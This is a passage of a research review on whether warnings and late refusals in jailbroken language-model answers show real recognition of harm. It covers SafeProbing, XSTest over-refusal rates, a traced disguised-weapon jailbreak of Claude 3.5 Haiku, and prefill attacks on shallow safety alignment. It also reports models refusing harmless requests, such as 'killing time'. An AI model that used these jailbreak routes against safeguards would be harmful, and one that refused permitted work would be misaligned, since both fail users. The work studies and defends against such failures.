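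*GuardianBench* also has a rough counterpart to the harmful answer with a caveat. In only 5.3% of the errors where a model missed a hazard, the model described the action as unsafe but approved it anyway. The rate for jailbroken chat models could be very different, because nobody was trying to jailbreak the models in this test and they had to give a verdict on safety.

*ReasoningShield* (2025) presents a model for detecting harm in reasoning traces. To judge specificity, human annotators gave a detector credit only if its analysis identified something in the trace that supported the verdict. They also checked how often each detector found danger in safe traces.

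| | ReasoningShield-3B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found real evidence in the 120 risky traces | 89.2% | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| Found false evidence in the 80 safe traces | 0% | 3.75% | 43.75% |

Llama looks only slightly worse than Qwen on the risky traces alone, but it also pointed to specific dangers in nearly half of the safe traces, where there were none. A model that writes caveats could likewise name plausible dangers whenever a topic sounds alarming. Some of its warnings would fit very well even if it couldn't tell a harmful answer from a harmless one.

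### A matching test

Researchers could measure specificity directly by showing people each warning without its answer and asking which harm the answer was about. A hypothetical study might use 400 warnings, 100 each from jailbroken answers about forged prescriptions, email fraud, drug misuse and home-made fireworks. Raters would choose one of these four harms for each warning.

The result can be expressed in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Choosing among four equally common harms takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the warnings carry 2 bits about the harm if the raters match every warning correctly. They carry 0 bits if every warning is identical, because the raters can then only guess.

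For results in between, let a be the share of correct matches. If the errors fall evenly on the three wrong harms, the information in the raters' choices is

I = 2 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/3)

With 55% correct, this gives 2 − 0.47 − 1.23, or about 0.29 bits. That accuracy is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but 0.29 bits is only about 15% of the information needed to identify the harm, so most of the wording would be interchangeable across harms.

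The pattern of the raters' errors can matter more than their accuracy. If the raters could always tell a danger to the user (drugs and fireworks) from a wrong done to someone else (forgery and fraud), and could only guess within each pair, they would be correct 50% of the time, but their choices would still give one bit of information about the harm.

| Invented result | Correct matches | Information about the harm |
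|---|---|---|
| All warnings are identical | 25% | 0 bits |
| Errors fall evenly on the wrong harms | 55% | 0.29 bits |
| Raters always choose the right pair but guess within it | 50% | 1 bit |
| Every match is correct | 100% | 2 bits |

In the third row, the models would be using one stock phrase for hazards and another for wrongdoing. A single coarse trigger could not produce that distinction, but the phrases would still fall far short of naming the particular harm.

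Raters may overlook clues, so their choices can understate the information in the warnings. A small sample can overstate it, because chance patterns look like information. With 40 warnings instead of 400, random guessing would produce an average of about 0.16 bits. Researchers can estimate this error by shuffling the harm labels and repeating the calculation.

The test still needs a control for topic. For each harmful request, the researchers would write a harmless one on the same subject, with similar vocabulary and the same format. For example, a request about forging a prescription could be paired with one about renewing a prescription online. If raters can match the warnings on the harmless answers to their topics just as well, then the 0.29 bits meas
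how well warnings follow the topic rather than the harm.

A second task would measure what harm adds. Raters would see a warning, learn its topic, and say whether it came from the harmful answer or the harmless one. If the two are equally common and the errors are balanced, the information is

I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

which is 0 bits at 50% correct and about 0.28 bits at 80%. The researchers should run this task once with only the answers that contain a warning, to test the wording, and once with all the answers, because the absence of a warning can also be informative.

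The study needs a separate control for echoing, because a warning that mentions a "forged prescription" is easy to match to its request even if the model only copied those words from it. The researchers could mask any words that the warning shares with the request, or use requests that describe the act without naming the offence. They could also have other raters sort the warnings by whether they concern the user's safety, a victim or the law, and then calculate the results for each group.

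Knowledge of the topic would be enough to explain the fit if the only warnings that fit their answers were those about the user's safety. That explanation would be much less likely if warnings on harmful answers identified the right victim when the request had mentioned none, and warnings on the matching harmless answers mentioned no victim.

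## Whether a stock warning becomes likelier after harmful text

Researchers can use a model's token probabilities to measure how likely a stock warning was at any point in a jailbroken answer, even if the model never wrote it. If harm triggers caveats, the warning should be more probable after harmful text than after harmless text.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* with a method called SafeProbing. They had noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a disclaimer after harmful content, and inferred that a model retains some awareness of harm while it writes. They argue that the model's tendency to continue fluently usually keeps that awareness out of the text. They designed SafeProbing to bring it out and use it to stop jailbreaks.

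### How SafeProbing works

The method checks an answer while the model is still writing it:

1. Pause the answer and add the words "Note that this is".
2. Find the probability that the model gives to each token of "illegal and unethical", taking the tokens in order.
3. Convert these probabilities into an average loss.
4. If the loss is below a threshold, replace the answer with a fixed refusal. Otherwise, remove the added words and let the model continue.

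The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of its probability. A token that the model considers certain has a loss of 0, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. A low loss therefore means that the model finds the wording likely. For the whole phrase, the average loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(dᵢ | x, y, s, d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

where x is the request, y is the answer so far, s is "Note that this is", and d₁ to dₙ are the tokens of "illegal and unethical".

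An average loss of L corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of e^(−L) per token. At the usual threshold of 2.0, this is about 14%, so SafeProbing stops the answer when the model gives the phrase's tokens a typical probability above that.

In the main experiments, the researchers checked a random 20% of the positions in each answer, or about 100 checks for a 500-token answer. They also fine-tuned a copy of each model on about 900 labelled examples to assign the warning a high probability after harmful answers and a low probability after harmless ones. This copy did the checking while the original model wrote the answer.

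The training improves the defence but also teaches the model to associate harmful text with a warning. Results from models without this training are therefore better evidence of what a model had already learned.

### What untrained models show

Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested the untrained method on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B against three classes of attack. One searches automatically for jailbreak strategies, one disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it, and one nests a rewritten request inside another task. The table shows the average defence success, the share of harmful prompts that ended in a safe output according to a separate safety model, and how many harmless XSTest prompts the method flagged.

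| Loss threshold | Probability per token | Qwen: defence success | Qwen: harmless prompts flagged | Mistral: defence success | Mistral: harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 75.1% | 10 | 69.5% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 84.7% | 15 | 80.4% | 4 |
| 2.0 | 0.14 | 90.3% | 23 | 87.4% | 17 |
| 2.5 | 0.08 | 93.1% | 38 | 93.1% | 51 |

On average, 17.6% of these prompts for Qwen and 10.5% for Mistral would have ended safely without any defence. Of the remaining harmful answers, the untrained method at a threshold of 2.0 stopped about 88% from Qwen and 86% from Mistral. At the same threshold, it raised false alarms on 9% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts for Qwen and 7% for Mistral. The phrase "illegal and unethical" evidently becomes much more likely at some point in a typical jailbroken answer than it does in most answers to harmless but alarming questions.

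The association is weaker in some other models. On a different set of harmful requests, the untrained method successfully defended Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B against 89% to 100% of attacks of three kinds. It succeeded against only 48%, 50% and 55%, respectively, of attacks that disguised the request and had the model reconstruct it. For about half of those prompts, the models gave a harmful answer without the warning becoming likely enough to trigger the defence.

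An independent comparison, *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also found that SafeProbing works well as a defence. It cut the average success rate of nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 34.0% to 5.1%, and that of an attack that presents the request as code from 62% to 4%. Chua and colleagues had found the weakest harm signal with attacks of that class, so the warning may become likely even when the internal signal is faint. But the two teams used different attacks, and SafeProbing's success as a defence doesn't show what the warning's probability depends on.

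### When the warning becomes likely

Checking how likely the warning is at different points in one answer has an advantage over comparing separate answers, because the request stays the same throughout. If the warning becomes more likely partway through, the text the model has just written must be the cause.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model answers a request about identity theft. The opening paragraph mentions identity theft, stolen information and fraud, but the loss on the warning there is 4.37, a probability of about 0.01 per token. When the answer turns to ways of obtaining people's details, the loss falls to 0.16, a probability of 0.85 per token. It rises to 5.29 at the end, where the answer says that organizations can use this knowledge to protect themselves. The warning apparently became likely when the answer described how to commit the crime, rather than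 when it just named it.

This is only one example, and the losses probably come from the trained copy of the model, since the researchers use the example to illustrate the full defence. They also ran a larger test of timing with the trained copy, comparing checking the answer once when finished with checking it repeatedly during writing. The results below are for the attack that searches for jailbreak strategies.

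| Model | No defence | Check at the end only | Checks during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.7% | 28.8% | 96.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 86.9% | 99.0% |

For Qwen, checking at the end of the answer hardly helped, while checking during the answer stopped nearly every attack. The difference was much smaller for Mistral, so the warning doesn't always become unlikely again by the end of an answer.

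Part of the improvement may come from the number of checks. A method that stops an answer if the loss falls below the threshold at any of 100 checks has many more chances to stop it than a method with one check. Even if the loss varied only at random, its lowest value would tend to be lower with more checks.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, though. The trained method checked harmless answers just as repeatedly, but flagged only 18 XSTest prompts for Qwen and 11 for Mistral. Reducing the checks from 20% of positions to 5% lowered Qwen's defence success only from 96.0% to 93.1%, which would be surprising if the method depended on rare accidents. The untrained Qwen model showed a similar pattern, because the lowest losses in harmful and harmless answers overlapped less than the losses at the end. Researchers could remove the remaining doubt by comparing one check at the end with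 one at a random earlier point.

Checking at a fixed position can also miss harm in the prompt. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested probes that read only the activation at the last token of a prompt. They detected 72.2% of jailbreaks for Llama, 86.9% for Mistral and 63.6% for OLMo3. Giving the probes more capacity did not reliably help.

The disclaimers that inspired SafeProbing came after harmful content, but the end of an answer is where the probe detects harm least well in Qwen. This result fits poorly with the inference that the researchers drew from those disclaimers. A closing warning from Qwen may therefore reflect the usual form of an answer more than the signal that SafeProbing measures.

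The high loss at the end may have another cause. One example answer is a table whose last row is an instruction to include a disclaimer about legality and ethics. The loss there is 5.91, perhaps because a second warning straight after the first would be redundant. So a high loss doesn't always mean that the model has failed to detect harm.

### Why the wording matters

Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared four endings for "Note that this is", using the untrained Qwen model and harmful answers from one automated attack. For each ending, they recorded the lowest loss during each answer. The table shows the average of these values and the range of the middle 80%.

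| Ending | Mean loss | Middle 80% | Probability per token at the mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "illegal and unethical" | 0.58 | 0.11 to 1.41 | 0.56 |
| "against the law" | 2.28 | 1.37 to 3.26 | 0.10 |
| "unethical and dangerous" | 2.97 | 2.02 to 3.88 | 0.05 |
| "not allowed and harmful" | 4.39 | 3.76 to 4.96 | 0.01 |

"Illegal" and "against the law" mean the same thing, but the tokens of "illegal and unethical" are more than five times as probable as those of "against the law", and the ranges hardly overlap. If the warning reflected only recognition that the content is illegal, we would expect the wording to matter less. The difference suggests that "illegal and unethical" is a memorized stock phrase.

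The wording also affects how aware of the harm the model seems. With "not allowed and harmful" and the same threshold of 2.0, the method would have missed more than 90% of these harmful answers. A researcher who tried only that wording might have concluded that Qwen didn't recognize the harm at all.

Averaging over tokens exaggerates the probability of some phrases. Suppose that "illegal and unethical" has four tokens, and that the model gives the first a probability of only 0.10 but each of the others 0.99, because they complete a familiar phrase. The average loss is

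(2.30 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 4 ≈ 0.58

which matches the measured value. The figure of 0.56 per token is therefore compatible with only a 10% chance of the word "illegal". Researchers could report the loss on the first token separately, since the later ones may mostly measure how fixed the phrase is.

Even without this problem, phrases with the same meaning split probability between them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes a multiple-choice question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model gives much of the probability to "bathtub", which isn't one of the options. Similarly, a low probability for "against the law" may only mean that the model would normally produce "illegal" instead.

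Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by comparing each answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral text from the same kind of task:

p(answer | question) / p(answer | neutral text)

A phrase that is rare in all contexts then no longer scores lower than a common one just because it is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on one set of common-sense questions from 61.0% to 66.7%, though it did worse than raw probabilities on some other tests.

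For warnings, the correction would subtract each phrase's loss after harmful text from its loss after harmless text, which would show how much more likely the harmful text makes the phrase. Zhao, Wang and colleagues didn't report losses on harmless text for the four endings, so the comparison of phrases shows which wording Qwen is most likely to use, but not how much harmful text changes the likelihood of each.

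The phrase "illegal and unethical" does have a harmless baseline, from experiments with models that also read images. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average of the lowest losses was 4.74 for harmless inputs and between 0.71 and 1.70 for three kinds of attack. The probability per token was therefore about 0.01 for harmless inputs and between 0.18 and 0.49 for the attacks. So the phrase's probability depends on the content of the input, even if the phrase is also a formula.

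Measuring the loss of the other phrases on harmless text would help show what kind of sensitivity this is. Suppose that "illegal and unethical" had a loss of 5.0 on harmless text and "against the law" had a loss of 6.7. Harmful text would then lower both by about 4.4, and the gap between them would come only from wording. We would expect this if the model represented something about illegality and was more likely to express it one way than the other. But if "against the law" had a loss of about 2.3 on both harmless and harmful text, harmful text would be making one stock phrase likelier without making a close paraphrase any likelier.

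Another useful control would be a sentence with the opposite meaning, such as "Note that this is perfectly legal". Text about crime may make any remark about the law more likely. If harmful instructions raised the probability of this sentence as much as that of the warning, the model would be responding to the subject of law and not to wrongdoing.

### Whether pretraining supplies the association

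Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe Qwen as strongly aligned and Mistral as weakly aligned. On harmful requests without a jailbreak, Qwen's output was safe 99.6% of the time and Mistral's only 44.4%. But the untrained probe worked almost as well on Mistral as on Qwen, and its average defence success was the same for both models at a threshold of 2.5.

The researchers take this to mean that SafeProbing doesn't depend on strong safety training. If so, models may learn to associate harmful text with the warning largely during pretraining. People writing online often describe a crime and then remark that it is illegal. If a model learned the pattern from such text, the warning in a jailbroken output would not be a remnant of a suppressed safety mechanism.

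*Safety Pretraining* (2025) shows how pretraining could create such an association. The researchers inserted a special warning token at random places in each unsafe passage of the training text, adding up to 5% of the passage's length. They never put the token in safe text. When the model generates text, the token's probability helps identify continuations likely to become unsafe. Warnings on ordinary web pages are much less consistent, so an association learned from them would probably be weaker.

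Mistral's results don't settle the question, because its developers had also fine-tuned it to act as an assistant. The fine-tuning examples may have included caveats, even if they did little to teach refusal. A good control would be to run the untrained probe on the base model and on the assistant made from it, using the same harmful and harmless texts. If the probe separates the two kinds of text just as well in the base model, fine-tuning isn't needed for the association between harmful text and warnings.

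A more demanding version would control the model's training text. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Qwen1.5 models that differed in their earlier exposure to harmful material but then had the same safety training. Hazardous concepts generally remained more accessible in the exposed models' internal activations. Researchers could study caveats with similar pairs by removing warnings from one model's training text and leaving them in the other's.

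### Whether a forced opening shows what the model would write

SafeProbing supplies the words "Note that this is", but a model that writes its own caveat has to produce them too. If y is the answer so far, s the opening and d the rest of the warning, then

p(s, d | x, y) = p(s | x, y) × p(d | x, y, s)

and SafeProbing measures only the last term. If the opening had a probability of 0.001 and the rest a probability of 0.1, the model would write this warning at that point only once in 10,000 attempts. A strong result from the probe is therefore compatible with a model that almost never warns anyone.

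"Note that this is" also tends to introduce a qualification, although Zhao, Wang and colleagues call it neutral. This tendency can't explain why the warning is more likely after harmful text, since the opening is the same in both cases. But it may make the warning seem more likely than it would be without that opening.

Two studies have measured the start of an answer, where safety training has its strongest effect, but without this particular opening. *Prefix Probing* (2025) reports that models give stock refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot" a higher probability after harmful prompts than after harmless ones. According to *SafeDecoding* (2024), disclaimers remain among the most likely options even when a jailbreak has made a harmful continuation more probable. A warning can therefore be fairly likely without being the most likely continuation.

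*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) tested later positions by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. The marker contains no warning. A simple classifier trained on the activations at the marker distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy on validation data. It also worked on a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse after the marker. So a model can carry information about harm mid-answer even when no moral phrase has been inserted.

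But the marker isn't entirely neutral, because safety training teaches models to refuse right after it. Zhang and colleagues found that the activations at the last ordinary token were much harder to separate. Information about harm may be present during normal writing but have little influence on the next word until something prompts the model to use it.

To test whether the signal produces spontaneous caveats, researchers would need to drop the forced opening. They could stop harmful and harmless answers at the ends of sentences, let the model continue many times from each point, and count warnings in any wording. *Bergeron* (2023), which proposes another defence, notes that the probability of a disclaimer is difficult to measure directly, but repeated sampling gives an estimate. If a low SafeProbing loss predicted more caveats at the same points, that would connect the probe to what the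 model writes without the forced opening.

### Whether topic stands in for harm

The harmful texts in these experiments are mostly about crimes, while the harmless ones include answers about topics like arithmetic and acne. A model that had only learned to associate crime with the phrase "illegal and unethical" would easily tell them apart. The XSTest results are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because alarming words in a harmless question usually didn't trigger the defence. But they don't rule out a learned association, because an answer about a stolen car in a video game may contain little that resembles instructions for a real theft.

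Probes that read activations have a similar weakness. *False Sense of Security* (2026) argues that those trained to detect malicious prompts rely on surface patterns and therefore generalize poorly. One of its tests uses semantically cleaned datasets. SafeProbing needs the same control as Chua's harm direction, comparing harmful and harmless texts that share a topic and format, such as a burglar's guide to opening a lock and a locksmith's guide to the same task. If the warning became likely after both texts, topic or format alone could explain the result.

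Legal but cruel acts would test whether the signal extends beyond crime. A message designed to humiliate a former partner may break no law, so "cruel and unethical" would describe it better than "illegal and unethical". A model that detects harm in general should assign a higher probability to "cruel and unethical" after such a message than after a kind one on the same subject.

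## Whether late refusals respond to words or to meaning

A late refusal comes after the model has begun to comply, so something in the text it has just written may have triggered the refusal. Closing caveats also follow harmful text, and they often use the same words as late refusals, such as "illegal" and "unethical". If late refusals respond to the meaning of a passage, closing caveats may well do so too, but if a single alarming word is enough to trigger a late refusal, the habit view becomes more plausible.

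A refusal's timing alone doesn't show that the preceding text triggered it. If a model had a fixed 5% chance of switching to a refusal after each sentence, regardless of what it had written, about 40% of ten-sentence answers would end in a refusal, and none of those refusals would be a response to the text. Researchers therefore have to show that refusals are more likely after some sentences than after others.

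### A four-way test

The sentence just before a possible refusal may have an alarming word, a harmful meaning, both, or neither. The table gives an example of each case, using petty theft for the harmful ones.

| | Harmful meaning | Harmless meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming word | "To steal the parcel, wait until your neighbour goes out" | "To steal second base, wait until the pitcher looks away" |
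| No alarming word | "Wait until your neighbour goes out, then take her parcel home" | "Wait until the rain stops, then take your parcel home" |

To run the test, researchers would put each of the four sentences at the end of an unfinished answer, let the model continue each version many times, and count the refusals. The request should be the same for all four. "Continue these notes" would work because any of the sentences could follow it.

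The plain habit view predicts more refusals after the two sentences containing "steal", while the recognition view predicts more after the two about the neighbour's parcel. The echo-or-justification view makes no clear prediction about refusals, but predicts more excuses after the sentences about the neighbour, because the others need no excuse.

Let r(w, h) be the refusal rate, where w is 1 if the sentence has an alarming word and 0 if not, and h is 1 if its meaning is harmful and 0 if not. The average effects are

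word effect = ½ [r(1, 1) − r(0, 1) + r(1, 0) − r(0, 0)]

meaning effect = ½ [r(1, 1) − r(1, 0) + r(0, 1) − r(0, 0)]

Suppose the model refuses 60% of the time when the sentence has both an alarming word and a harmful meaning, 40% with the harmful meaning alone, 10% with the word alone and 2% with neither. On average, the word then raises the refusal rate by 14 percentage points and the meaning raises it by 44, so meaning matters more but the word still has some influence.

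The averages can also mislead. If the model refused 60% of the time when both the word and the meaning were present and 2% of the time in every other case, each would have an average effect of 29 points, although neither would have any effect alone. Researchers should therefore report all four rates.

Most of the existing evidence concerns requests, not unfinished answers, and it covers the four combinations unevenly.

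### Alarming words in harmless requests

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested alarming words in both harmless and unsafe prompts. They wrote 250 harmless prompts, which later studies reused, and 200 unsafe counterparts that changed as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". They read every response and labelled it as compliance, a full refusal or a partial refusal, which mixes refusing with answering.

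The table shows their results for models from 2023. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation.

| Model | Harmless: full refusal | Harmless: partial refusal | Unsafe: full refusal | Unsafe: partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
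| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute refusals of harmless prompts to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to a word like "killing" regardless of context. But a model that reacted only to such words would refuse the harmless and unsafe prompts at similar rates, because both sets contain them. Even Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and 99.5% of the unsafe ones, so something besides the shared words made a large difference. That could be the meaning of the request, or a cruder cue such as "kill" appearing near "person".

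The partial refusals are closer to caveats. When someone asked for ways of killing time at an airport, Llama 2 said it could not suggest harmful or illegal activities, then offered "safe and legal" ways to pass the time. This is a generic caveat on a harmless answer, as the habit view predicts. With its original system prompt, the model gave partial refusals to 68% of the prompts that used figurative language.

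Some full refusals suggest that the model detected the harmless context but did not use it. When asked how to kill someone in a video game, Llama 2 refused to explain how to do so "whether in a video game or in real life".

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that look unsafe.

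XSTest has been public since 2023, and developers may have trained their models on similar examples, so the low rates don't show that alarming words have stopped influencing refusals in general. The high rates on FalseReject don't show that these words still influence refusals either, because its prompts may resemble harmful requests in meaning as well as wording.

Jordan also found that GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. A search for such openings flagged 32.8% of its responses, but the two judge models agreed on a refusal in only 20.9%. The contradiction in Llama 2's partial refusals evidently persists in GPT-5 mini.

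In commercial products, a refusal may come from a separate classifier rather than the model. Of the prompts that Jordan sent to Opus 5, a classifier blocked 794 and the model itself refused 790. Such a classifier can stop a response before the model starts writing or partway through. An answer that breaks off is therefore poor evidence about the model, while a written refusal is more likely to be the model's own.

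*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models are more likely to refuse when the prompt invokes legal authority, even though this context makes the request more legitimate. Perhaps the models associate the language of criminal law with harmful requests, even when the person has a good reason for asking.

### How training can tie refusals to words

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) traced part of the problem to stock phrases in the training examples. They fine-tuned four small base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. They split each safe response into a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what was wrong with the request.

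Llama 3.1 8B complied with 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts when the examples contained both parts, and with 71% when they contained only the explanation. The model still complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in one test set and 6% in another.

The wording of the refusal was only part of the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, the model still complied with only 44% of the harmless prompts. Any fixed opening seems to have encouraged the model to rely on superficial features of the request. Similarly, training a model to put the same moral remark in every cautious answer could teach it to associate that remark with alarming words.

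In another experiment, Kim and Kim used the stock refusal only in training examples whose requests contained a particular keyword. They then tested the model on 50 harmless prompts for each keyword. The table shows how often the model complied.

| Keyword in the harmless prompt | Training with explanations only | Stock refusal tied to this keyword | Stock refusal tied to another keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
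| Drug | 80% | 70% | 80% to 86% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 80% to 86% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 64% to 70% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88% to 90% |

The results for "shoot" and "steal" are the clearest sign that the model tied the refusal to a word. The fall for "kill" amounts to only three prompts. Most of the large fall for "money" is not specific to that keyword, because compliance fell to 42% with every other keyword the researchers used.

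Moving the stock refusal from the start of the safe response to the end also raised compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts from 39% to 60%. Explanations that named the particular act produced 80% compliance, compared with 66% for generic ones. If caveats behave similarly, a model trained on harm-specific caveats should attach them to harmless answers less often than one trained on generic caveats. The study did not test this, and its late refusals followed an explanation of the harm, not a partly compliant answer.

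A model can also learn to refuse in response to words that aren't alarming. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) removed the harm from harmful training requests but kept the rest. For example, a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. A Llama 3 model stripped of its refusals refused about 4% of these harmless versions before safety training on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, and 71% afterward.

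Xue and colleagues then rewrote the harmless requests to be less and less like the originals. The refusal rate fell to 45% for the most distant versions, still far above the 2% before training. The model had apparently learned to associate refusal with the surrounding subject, such as offices and documents, not just with the theft. The four-way test would therefore need sentences on the same subject in every cell.

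### Harm without alarming words

XSTest has no requests that use innocent words but have a harmful meaning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes one in its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Haiku refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but would advertise either product separately.

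Neither word is alarming on its own, so a list of dangerous words would not explain the refusal. However, warnings against mixing these products are common, and the model may have learned to refuse when the two appear together. An unfamiliar combination with the same kind of danger would be a better test of whether the model infers the danger from what the mixture would do.

Jordan provides broader evidence that current models respond to what an answer would let someone do. He took 265 requests that the models sometimes refused, each asking for something usable such as instructions, code or a message to send. When he rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time. If the rewriting had made no difference, only about 29 would have been answered every time by chance.

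A model that refused because of the topic would have kept refusing many of these requests. But the rewriting may also have removed some alarming words, and the original requests were borderline cases that the models refused only sometimes. The experiment left out the plainly harmful requests in Jordan's collection.

Disguised requests are a harder case because the model may not have connected their parts when it starts to answer. It may then state the harmful meaning plainly in its answer, which gives researchers a chance to see what triggers a late refusal.

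### A late refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues examined one such case in detail. They gave Haiku a disguised request for instructions to make a weapon. The model gave some harmful information and then refused to continue.

The researchers describe Haiku's internal activity as features, patterns that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They used an approximation of Haiku that is easier to interpret to trace which features made each word more likely. They then strengthened or suppressed features in Haiku itself to see whether its output changed as expected.

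When someone made the same request openly, features for the weapon combined with the word "make" to activate features for making it. Those activated more general features for harmful requests, which led to a refusal. With the disguised request, events went differently:

1. The model wrote the name of the weapon without first forming an internal representation of the whole word. Separate parts of the prompt each contributed to the correct output.
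2. Once the name was there, two features that seemed related to harmful requests or refusals became active, but only at about 30% and 10% of their strength for the open request.
3. The model began a sentence about making the weapon, mostly by copying words and following grammar.
4. When that opening had put the request into plain words, features for making the weapon reached roughly 80% of their strength for the open request.
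5. The model finished the sentence, began the next one with "However", and said that it could not provide detailed instructions.

So the weapon's name alone does not seem to have triggered the refusal. The researchers tested this by strengthening a feature for making the weapon at the point where the model had written only the weapon's name. This activated the features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse at once. When they instead strengthened features that respond to the name in more general contexts, the probability of a refusal rose from almost nothing to at most 6%, and a refusal never became the most likely outcome.

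This is direct evidence that the combination of the weapon and the request to make it mattered more than the name. But the successful intervention set the feature to ten times the strength it later reached naturally, so it shows that the feature can cause a refusal but doesn't establish that its natural strength would have been enough.

The experiment also leaves open whether the model responded to the meaning of the request or to a familiar phrase. A model could learn to react to the phrase "to make" followed by a weapon's name, rather than to the name alone. Researchers could check by having the model continue equivalent instructions that never named the weapon or stated the purpose. They could also put the same phrase in a harmless setting, such as a question about building the weapon in a video game. If the features for harmful requests respond to meaning, they should be active in the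 first case and weak in the second.

Haiku's refusal counts against the claim that late refusals respond only to individual alarming words, but a single case can't show how often they depend on the words' combined meaning. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs and say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They chose successful examples to present, and those may involve simpler mechanisms than the rest.

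The result also depended on the exact wording of the disguised prompt. With slight changes, the model was likely to refuse as soon as it had restated the request. The result could be different for another jailbreak or another model.

### The pull of an unfinished sentence

Haiku did not stop as soon as the features for making the weapon became active. Just after restating the request, it had only about a 5% chance of beginning a refusal. A little later in the sentence, about 30% of its possible continuations avoided giving specifics. Once it started giving specifics, it was very likely to continue until the end of the sentence or clause.

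Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to grammar and consistency with what the model had already written. A sentence that starts explaining how to do something creates a strong expectation that the explanation will continue. "However, I cannot" fits much better at the start of the next sentence than in the middle of a list.

The word just before a late refusal may therefore not be what triggered it, because the relevant features may have become active much earlier in the sentence. To find the trigger, researchers would need to measure both the probability of refusal and the model's internal activity throughout the answer.

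The researchers also tested features that respond to the start of a new sentence. When they suppressed these features but kept the model's attention, which carries information between tokens, fixed, the model mostly refused directly instead of writing "However". When they let attention change as well, the model continued to comply. The start of a sentence therefore seems to help trigger the refusal, but part of the mechanism runs through attention, which their method can't trace. In another example, an answer without sentence breaks continued without a refusal.

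Most caveats are also whole sentences, so grammar should push them towards the same places whatever causes them. SafeProbing's in-progress checks create a new place for a warning to start wherever they interrupt the answer, which may help explain why warnings are likely mid-answer in those checks.

### Why late refusals are rare

Haiku's late refusal is unusual partly because safety training has mostly taught models how to begin an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), the researchers compared chat models with their base models. They gave both models the same harmful answers and measured how much their predictions differed at each token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

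D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the chat and base models give to a possible next token v, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is 0 when the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

Qi and colleagues suggest that both main stages of fine-tuning have this effect. People who write example answers don't naturally start helping with a harmful request and then refuse several sentences later. In preference training, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

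The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of these requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers were forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", because it had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal.

When Qi and colleagues started chat models' answers with harmful text, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to more than 50% as the supplied text grew longer. A model that doesn't refuse at the start often fails to refuse later.

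A refusal that follows automatically from its opening words can also be indiscriminate. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that an apologetic opening makes a base model refuse harmless requests, such as one to stop a Python process, as well as unsafe ones. The model was more selective when the opening included "Okay". Both results fit the idea that the first few words can influence the rest of an answer, but the opening did not always override the content of the request.

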